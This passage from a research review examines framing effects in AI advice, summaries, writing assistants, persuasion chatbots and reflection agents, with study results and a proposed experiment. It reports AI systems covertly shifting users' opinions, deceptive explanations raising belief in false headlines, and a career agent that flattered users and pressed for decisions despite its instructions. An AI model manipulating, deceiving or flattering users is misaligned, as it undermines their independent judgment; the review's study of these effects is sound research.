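Direct reversals were rare, but at least 92% of the changes made the advice more discouraging under the loss wording. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, three quarters of the switches on the disease problem followed the frame. The models answered each version without access to the other, so they had no earlier answer to repeat.

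The rate varied from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without GPT-4o-mini, the average was about 27%. The models also rated the proposed action as riskier under the loss wording, especially when success was unlikely. Three human raters who didn't know which wording a model had received also judged that its answers conveyed more risk under the loss wording (3.5 out of 5) than under the gain wording (3.2).

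Responding to the user's wording is sometimes reasonable. On Sher and McKenzie's account, a user who mentions the chance of failure may be revealing doubts, and a good adviser might consider those doubts. But users often copy their figures from a leaflet or a sales brochure. The advice then repeats the leaflet's frame, and users may mistake it for a second opinion. A reflection agent that repeated the user's wording in its questions could have the same effect.

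#### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. The first told the models to identify the probabilities of both success and failure and to ignore how the user had phrased them. The second replaced the user's figure with a sentence giving both probabilities. The models answered every prompt three times, which shows how much their advice varies by chance.

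| What the models received | How often the advice differed |
|---|---|
| Gain and loss wordings | 34.20% |
| Gain and loss wordings, with the instruction | 22.83% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.68% |
| The same wording twice | 7.12% |

The researchers rewrote the gain and loss versions as the same sentence, which stated both probabilities, so the models were answering identical prompts and the method was bound to succeed. The framing effect does seem to have disappeared, since the remaining disagreement is no larger than the disagreement between repeated answers to one wording. The method is still useful because a developer could build it into a product, but it removes the frame before the prompt reaches the model and leaves the model as sensitive to wording as before.

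The shared sentence also has a frame, because it always gives the chance of success first. Query theory predicts that order matters for people, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that the order of options strongly influenced many models. If the chance of failure came first, the advice might be just as consistent but more discouraging. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, though they point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

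The instruction is closer to asking a person to restate the problem, which should weaken a frame if the missing-description hypothesis is right. The instruction cut the changes by a third. The required answer format may have limited the effect because it put the recommendation before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers would have had to give its recommendation before writing the restatement.

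#### Emphasis instead of probabilities

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to emphasis framing. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to stress certain values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to sound more vivid. On average, the rewriting changed 28.6% of the decisions made by three small open models.

That figure overstates the effect of framing, because ordinary paraphrases changed about 18% of decisions. Stressing values had the clearest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions depending on the model, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. Vivid language had no more effect than paraphrasing. Some of the rewriting seems to have changed more than emphasis. In one example, a post with harmful ideology becomes a post with a contested idea that raises an open debate, and a reader could reasonably judge the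 two differently.

Existing remedies, including instructions in the prompt, made these models more sensitive to framing. A method that adjusted the models' internal states reduced that sensitivity. Users can tell a model to look for a missing probability, but there is no equally simple way to restore every value that a story leaves out.

### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so comparing them with other models is another way to test whether deliberation reduces framing effects. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between gambles. Reasoning models were nearly insensitive to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, while conversational models were highly sensitive, more so than the people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

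Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models that resisted framing in Ge and colleagues' gambles, but in Zhang and colleagues' main test, framing changed 33% of its advice and 33% of GPT-5's. The rate was about 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. But on the 32 conversational scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 14%, the lowest of the three models tested, so its sensitivity to framing seems to depend heavily on the scenarios or their style.

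One likely reason for the difference is that a model can calculate the answer to a gamble. If it picks the option with the higher average payoff, the wording won't affect its choice. No calculation settles whether to put 40% of one's savings into a friend's startup with a 60% chance of success, because the answer depends on what failure would cost and how much risk the person can bear. Likewise, calculation settles the bat-and-ball problem but not the disease problem.

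Ge and colleagues' test may not have measured framing in the strict sense either. Under their formula, a model is consistent if it chooses one gamble in the gain version and the other in the loss version. This suggests the loss version turned the prizes into actual losses, which would make it a different problem rather than the same one redescribed.

### Summaries that change the tone

A summary leaves things out, so it can change the emphasis of a text without containing anything false. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

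Most of these changes were moderate:

| | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 22–26% | 15–16% for three models, 35% for the fourth |
| Most common change | Negative to neutral (9–13%) | Positive to neutral (6–7% for three models, 21% for the fourth) |
| Positive to negative, or the reverse | Under 1% | 2–4% |

The summaries of reviews toned down praise more often than they added it. In the summaries of news interviews, changes from neutral to negative were almost as common as changes from negative to neutral, so they didn't consistently shift the tone in one direction.

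Classifier errors could account for some of this. If the classifier mislabelled a random 10% of texts, nearly a fifth of summaries that kept the original tone would appear to have changed it. The four models were also small or old (GPT-3.5-turbo was the best known), so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

Tone is also only part of framing. A summary of a debate about pensions could keep a neutral tone while mentioning only the cost. Alessa and colleagues came closer to measuring emphasis by checking which part of the original each summary resembled most. About 6% of summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. If a review opens with praise and then describes faults, such a summary could make the product sound better than the reviewer thought it was. However, news interviews often introduce their main points at the start, so a good summary might also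 resemble the beginning.

One tested remedy made the model less likely to use negative words. This could stop a neutral text from turning negative, but it might also soften a reviewer's justified complaint, which would change the framing in the other direction.

Alessa and colleagues assumed from earlier framing research that changes in tone would influence readers, but they did not show the summaries to any readers. An experimenter could test this assumption by randomly assigning shoppers to read the original reviews, summaries that keep their tone or summaries that change it, and then asking what they would buy. The average effect of a summary would probably be much smaller than the effect of one that changes the tone. If a fifth of summaries changed the tone, and each of those moved purchases by 10 percentage points in the same direction, the average effect would be 2 points.

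### Writing assistants that take a side

In an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested either arguments that it is good or arguments that it is bad. The suggestions influenced both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

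*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group received suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help.

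The group with the assistant was nearly half a point more favourable to testing than the control group, on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. These people selected themselves, but opponents of testing were probably the most likely to refuse the suggestions, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

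The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. Most people who received slanted suggestions thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Writing an essay is a form of deliberation, and it takes more effort than the one-sentence rationales that some framing experiments asked for. It didn't protect these writers, because some of the reasons they were considering came from the assistant. Query theory offers a partial explanation, since a suggestion can appear before the writer has thought of an opposing point. But the people who read the list also saw the arguments before writing, and the list influenced them less. Suggestions may have more influence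 because they appear while a person is forming a sentence, or because people come to believe what they have written. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that chatting with a persuasive AI system changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message it had written. About 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

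People may also resist an AI system less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against every participant's view on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI system argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. Arguing back less could make frames from AI systems more effective. The topics were trivial, though, and people may argue harder about politics.

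### Do warnings help?

In the second co-writing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in opinion.

Warnings worked better in experiments on conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read a warning that language models can be set up to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no significant benefit.

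The true reduction may be smaller. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points on a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning changed their answers by 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced that change by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations give different weights to the experiments and topics, so they needn't agree. Both estimates could also be too low. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's starting position, and extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time anyway, so part of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, and a warning can't prevent that part.

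Differences in wording may explain why a warning helped in conversation but not in co-writing. Orchinik and Rand's warning described one-sided emphasis, which is what people needed to look for. A passage from the co-writing paper, quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, compares its messages to the general notices on chatbots that they can make mistakes. But the co-writing messages can't have been entirely general, since Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people about the bias itself.

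The setting may matter more. In a conversation, the claims clearly come from the chatbot, and a person who has read a warning can discount them or argue back. A suggestion in the middle of an essay looks like something the writer might have written next. An experiment that gave both warnings in both settings could show whether the warning or the setting is responsible. The co-writing result also does not rule out a modest benefit, because the 1,097 participants were divided among several groups.

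Warnings don't weaken every kind of persuasion. *Just the Facts*, a 2026 study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI system would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who were told this, but by only 3.8 points when the system was instructed to avoid evidence and reasoned argument. Evidence may give people good reason to change their minds, whatever the speaker's motive. One-sided emphasis depends more on the audience not noticing what is missing, so a warning has more to correct.

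### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, people used a persuasive system that was certain to address the topic. In everyday use, the topic might never come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under those conditions with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation.

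| | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

If the three groups were equal in size, each estimate would have a margin of error below 0.1 standard deviations. The covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times the estimate, but it was clearly much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

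The result doesn't show that covert argument is weak when it reaches someone. The average effect depends on both exposure and strength:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

If the covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation but reached only 9% of people, the average effect would be 0.09 × 0.36 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations, about what the researchers found. The average would be about the same if the arguments reached everyone but were a tenth as persuasive. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. That conclusion is reasonable under either explanation, at least for a topic people seldom raise.

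Unintended slant may matter even less in politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but that ordinary informative conversations with the same models had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

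Advice is different because the user raises the topic and wants an answer. Someone who asks whether to start a treatment will read whatever frame the reply contains, so low exposure does not protect them. Unlike many voters, they may also have no settled opinion to rely on.

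## Trials of AI that prompts people to reflect

A reflection agent asks questions instead of giving advice, but its questions can still frame an issue in favour of one side, and people may not notice this when they come up with the answers themselves. The trials below tested how such agents affect discussions, opinions and doubts. None varied the agent's framing, so they give only indirect evidence on whether reflecting with an AI protects people from framing effects.

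### Where a reflection agent can frame a choice

Suppose Nadia earns $60,000 in a secure job, and a start-up offers her $75,000. The recruiter's email mentions that 80% of the people hired last year are still there. Nadia asks a reflection agent to help her think it over. The agent could influence her choice at four points:

| | Favours accepting | Favours staying |
|---|---|---|
| The question it asks first | What could you gain from this job? | What would you give up by leaving? |
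| The considerations it names | Pay, promotion, new skills | Security, colleagues, free time |
| How it restates "I'm tempted, but nervous" | You want this, though the change feels daunting | You have doubts, though the pay is tempting |
| When it asks for a decision | After she has listed the benefits | After she has listed the risks |

The first question the AI asks matters if early reasons crowd out later ones, as they do in query theory and as Wall and colleagues' experiments on the order of arguments suggest.

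The considerations an agent raises matter because people are poor judges of what they have left out. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote about a major life decision, such as whether to work part-time or full-time. The agent only introduced the topic and encouraged detail. People rated their reflections as broader and deeper than the researchers did using a coding scheme. If Nadia thinks she has covered everything, she is unlikely to notice that the agent never mentioned her free time.

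A summary of mixed feelings has to put one of them first. If Nadia accepts the summary, she may reason from it afterwards, and in the path-dependence model, accepting a claim limits what she can accept later. Asking her for a decision ends her search for reasons, so her answer depends on which reasons have come up by then. Asking early could also anchor her, because people often keep later answers consistent with their first.

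An agent can use the same four points to counter a frame. It could ask Nadia how many of last year's hires have left, which would supply the 20% the email leaves out. It could also ask for reasons against the option she prefers, repeat her words unchanged, and let her postpone the decision.

### Seven minutes of reflection before a discussion

The largest of these trials tested reflection as preparation for talking with other people. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

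Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes talking to a reflection agent, writing a reflection on their own or watching an unrelated video. They rated their agreement again, discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, and then gave a third rating. The agent and the writing task covered the same topics: the person's view, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed the agent to stay neutral, avoid praise and not try to change anyone's mind.

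A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected opposing arguments. Groups that had used the agent scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had written alone. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The agent's benefit appeared in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy (0.38 standard deviations). The 88 groups without such disagreement showed no sign of a benefit (0.04 standard deviations), though that estimate is imprecise.

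The same model was both reflection agent and judge, so it may have given higher scores to the kind of argument it had encouraged. That bias probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the model's group scores correlated at 0.88 with a second model's, and human ratings of 89 messages correlated at 0.70. The larger problem for framing is that good arguments score well even if they all share one frame, which Barisione also raised about balanced briefings.

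#### When people changed their minds

| | AI reflection | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average size of change from start to finish | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

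Of the people who watched the video, which was unrelated to the policies, 17.4% changed their rating, so people evidently don't use a seven-point scale very consistently. Compared with the video, the agent led about another 13% of people to change their rating, and writing led about another 6% to do so.

The agent seems to have moved some changes of opinion forward. People who had used it changed by 0.55 points on average during the discussion, compared with 0.70 for those who had watched the video. The figures also make it possible to estimate how much of the earlier change people reversed. If someone's rating moves by *a* and then by *b*, the amount reversed is

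(|*a*| + |*b*| − |*a* + *b*|)/2

Based on the averages, people reversed (0.42 + 0.55 − 0.73)/2 = 0.12 points of their earlier change with the agent and (0.24 + 0.70 − 0.79)/2 ≈ 0.08 points with the video. That is roughly 30% of the earlier change in both conditions, so the opinions people formed with the agent were not especially fragile.

Written reflection made people's stances slightly more extreme than the video did (d = 0.14). This fits the worry that people who think alone mostly collect arguments for what they already believe. The evidence is weak because this was one of 18 comparisons at that stage, without correction for multiple tests. The written group's stances were not significantly more extreme than the AI group's, and the difference from the video group disappeared after the discussion.

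In groups without opposing views, people in every condition became more extreme as they talked. The increase was smallest among those who had used the agent (0.24 points on a three-point scale, against 0.35 and 0.36 in the other conditions), but the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Did the agent steer people?

Li and colleagues infer from the similar total change in all three conditions that the agent did not systematically steer or over-influence people. But the average size of a change leaves out its direction. The average is one point whether everyone moves down by one point or half the group moves up by one point and the other half moves down by one point.

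The researchers also report that the average direction of change did not differ between conditions. This is better evidence that the agent did not push opinion, but it can rule out only a fairly strong push. Each condition had about 130 people per policy. If their changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 points on any one policy. Support for facial recognition fell by 0.34 points across all conditions, and the researchers could have missed a push of that size from the agent.

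The agent could also have pushed supporters towards opposition and opponents towards support, since it received each user's starting rating and its instructions allowed it to raise a competing consideration. That would make opinions more moderate without changing the average. There was no clear sign of this, as the opinions of people who had used the agent were about as extreme as those of people who had watched the video, with a difference of 0.06 points on the three-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.19).

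The discussion could have weakened the agent's influence before the final rating. Nadia might answer the recruiter as soon as she closes the chat, so the opinions people held just before the discussion are more relevant to her.

A more basic problem is that everyone who used the agent had the same one, with the same instructions, so the trial can't show how much the agent's framing matters. Comparing the agent with the video helps only partly, because any difference combines the effect of reflecting with the effect of the agent's particular questions, and the two could cancel out. Everyone also read the same briefing, so the trial can't show whether reflection weakened the effect of an earlier frame.

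The published conversations show how an agent's wording can matter. One mild supporter of the Medicaid requirement said that health is the greatest source of wealth. The agent took this to mean that people may need to be healthy before they can work, and asked how that fitted the principle that people should contribute in return for assistance. The user decided that the requirement was somewhat circular, and later told the group that it might treat people with health problems unfairly. The agent could have responded to the same remark by asking whether regular work improves health, a question that leads towards supporting the policy.

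In another conversation, a user who strongly opposed facial recognition was worried about privacy. The agent suggested that a supporter might accept some loss of privacy for public safety. The user's rating stayed at 1 throughout, but in the discussion the user mentioned catching criminals and finding missing people. A change of emphasis like this would not appear in the ratings.

The agent also chose which questions to pursue. Everyone who did the writing task got a question about what they did not know about the policy, and 41.7% admitted a gap. Only 21.5% of people who used the agent admitted one, probably because the agent did not always ask. In both conditions, people who admitted a gap rated their understanding of the policy lower.

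Most users rated the agent as neutral, but this is weak evidence of its neutrality, since in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, most people who received slanted writing suggestions also found them balanced. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even an agent carefully designed to be neutral could unintentionally steer opinion, and they call for audits.

### An audit of a career-reflection agent

One such audit began with a disappointing trial in which Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to reflect on their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a survey. They first tested 165 students, then a broader American sample in which 224 people completed the trial.

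In the second study, people who used the agent ended less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than those who used the form. They were also more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. The differences were small, with standardized coefficients between 0.04 and 0.13 in size. The programme was meant to help people commit as well as explore, though someone whose plan depended on one flattering description of a career may be right to hold it less firmly.

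To look for an explanation, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper written for a 2027 conference, coded all 17,930 turns of conversation from the two studies. Language models did most of the coding after the researchers had checked them against human coders. The audit compared what the agent did with what its designers had told it to do:

| Instruction in the second study | What the agent did |
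|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of turns |
| Don't be overly agreeable | Praised or reassured the user in 52% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the user in 1.2% of turns |
| Summarise occasionally | Restated or interpreted the user's words in 84% of turns |

Some of the praise was just a brief opener such as "Great", but about a third of all turns contained more substantial praise. More than half of the users completed all four days without any challenges. Asking for challenges seems to have made no difference, since the challenge rate was 1.1% in the first study, where the instructions did not mention them.

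Human coders disagreed most about what counted as a challenge, so the exact rate is uncertain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The audit still weakens any argument that an agent, including the one in Li and colleagues' trial, is neutral because it was instructed to be.

#### Pressing for a decision

The career programme required people to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy and a plan. The form asked for each decision once and accepted any answer. When the agent asked for a decision, about 15% of the 1,145 replies didn't give one, offering instead a combination of the options or "I don't know", for example. The agent almost always asked again, and 55% of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. Those commitments sounded less certain than others, averaging 3.8 on a five-point scale compared with about 4.3 for the others.

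The agent also praised the user in 45% of its requests for a decision, and often endorsed an option while asking the user to choose. This would be like telling Nadia that the start-up sounds like a great opportunity and then asking her whether to accept.

People who received more requests to decide reported more career doubt at the end, even after the researchers accounted for initial doubt, age and gender (β = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36). This is only a correlation, since indecisive people are likely both to receive more requests and to have more doubts afterwards, even if the requests do no harm.

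The evidence has other weaknesses. This was the only one of 32 such tests to remain significant after correction, and it included just 107 people. The link was weaker without the planning session, and it was not significant in the smaller first study. It was also weaker, and not significant, when the researchers counted only repeated requests (β = 0.12), which should matter most if pressure explains the link. But there were only 175 repeated requests, so that estimate is imprecise. An experiment that randomly assigned how often the agent asks could settle the matter.

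The agent's praise was not linked to doubt or commitment, even though its frequency ranged from 24% of turns for some users to 73% for others. The audit did not test whether people moved towards the options the agent praised, which is the outcome that matters for framing.

Nepal and colleagues recommend that agents ask for a decision once, treat "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking the user to choose. Developers could check transcripts for these rules, though nobody has yet shown that the rules reduce doubt. The rules would also give users more control over the pace than many designs do. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) reviewed a selection of 134 interactive systems, 51 of which set the pace for the user.

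### Questions that contain an answer

Questions can improve people's reasoning when there is an error to find. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some received explanations from an AI system that was always correct, some received the relevant information as a question, and some received no help. Those who received questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups.

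The questions gave a lot of guidance. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one statement that blamed video games for aggression because one player had stabbed another. The corresponding question was whether one player's aggression means that everyone who plays is aggressive. This identifies the weak step without giving the verdict, so the user only has to recognise that the answer is no.

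A question that directs people's attention to a flaw is useful if the system has found the right flaw. Danry and colleagues' system always had the right one, so their experiment didn't test what happens when a question directs attention to the wrong place. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones and increased belief in false headlines. A misleading question might be easier to resist than a misleading explanation because it leaves the conclusion open, or harder because people reach the conclusion themselves.

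Nadia's choice also has no logical error for the agent to point out. A reasonable question about what she would lose can still favour one side.

### When the AI supplies the feelings

Many choices depend on how a person feels about the options, and an AI system can influence that too. In *DiaryMate* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024), 24 students in South Korea kept a diary for ten days with a program that suggested up to five sentences at a time. The students asked for suggestions 932 times and used one in 434 of those cases.

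Some students replaced their own emotions with emotions the program suggested. One recalled having feelings before starting to write, but after reading the suggestions, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said." The same student said that the program sometimes suggested closing sentences when there was more to explore, which is another way a program can influence when reflection ends.

Other students used the suggestions to widen their view. One said they were like seeing how five different people think, and several checked the sentences against their own feelings to work out what they felt. Another student put the program's sentences in quotation marks to keep them separate from her own. Offering several versions may protect people better than offering one, for the same reason that a counterframe does. The study had no comparison group and relied heavily on interviews, so it shows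 that people sometimes adopt an AI system's emotional framing but not how often.

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate reframing. The researchers asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in more constructive terms. Most people felt less negative afterwards, but the new version felt less authentic and less like their own. Again there was no comparison group, so the writing itself or the passage of time may explain some of the improvement.

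These people could see a complete rewrite beside their original. A reflection agent usually restates the user's view in one sentence just before asking its next question, and the user may accept a small change of emphasis without noticing it.

### Protection or displacement?

A reflection agent could protect people from framing effects by making them consider what they would otherwise miss. Few people who read that 80% of hires stayed will think about the 20% who left, but an agent can ask about them every time. In Li and colleagues' trial, people who had used the agent also reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than those who had not, at least until the discussion.

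The agent can help even if it introduces framing of its own. Opposing frames tend to offset each other, so questions about what Nadia would lose could balance an enthusiastic email and leave her closer to her own priorities. Developers can randomize the order of the agent's questions so that it doesn't push all users the same way, and they can audit its conversations, which nobody can do with advice from friends.

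The first argument for displacement is that the agent's frame may match the original one. Zhang and colleagues found that models' advice often followed the user's wording. If Nadia pastes in the recruiter's email and the agent asks what she could achieve at such a stable company, the question will probably strengthen the email's frame.

If the agent's frame opposes the email's, it could overcorrect for the email and sway Nadia's decision itself. The agent's frame lasts for the whole conversation and is the last one she meets before deciding. She also supplies the reasons herself, so she has less cause to discount them than if the agent had argued with her. And one agent may ask millions of people about the same few concerns, whereas friends would raise different ones. In Li and colleagues' trial, the range of opinion within a group narrowed most among people who had used the agent. They may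 have understood each other better, or the agent may have given all three members the same things to think about. The difference between conditions could also be due to chance.

Separating protection from displacement requires an experiment that varies both the first frame and the frame of the AI's questions. None of the studies here does so. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that 80% of last year's hires stayed or that 20% left, then give them no questions, questions about gains or questions about losses. These invented figures show the share who would accept the job if the questions protected people from framing, and if they only displaced it:

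| | No questions | Questions about gains | Questions about losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection, "80% stayed" | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| Protection, "20% left" | 40% | 47% | 45% |
| Displacement, "80% stayed" | 60% | 61% | 46% |
| Displacement, "20% left" | 40% | 53% | 38% |

In both cases, the questions cut the effect of the email from 20 points to 8, so a trial that varied only the email would show the same success. The cases differ in the effect of the questions themselves, which is 2 points under protection and 15 under displacement.

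With six equal groups, researchers would need about 2,450 people for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 20 points to 8. They would need only about 520 for the same chance of detecting a 15-point effect of the questions, so serious displacement would be easier to detect than the protection. With the larger sample, they could also estimate the effect of the questions to within about 5 points. They could use the same design to test how the agent restates a person's view or when it asks for a decision.
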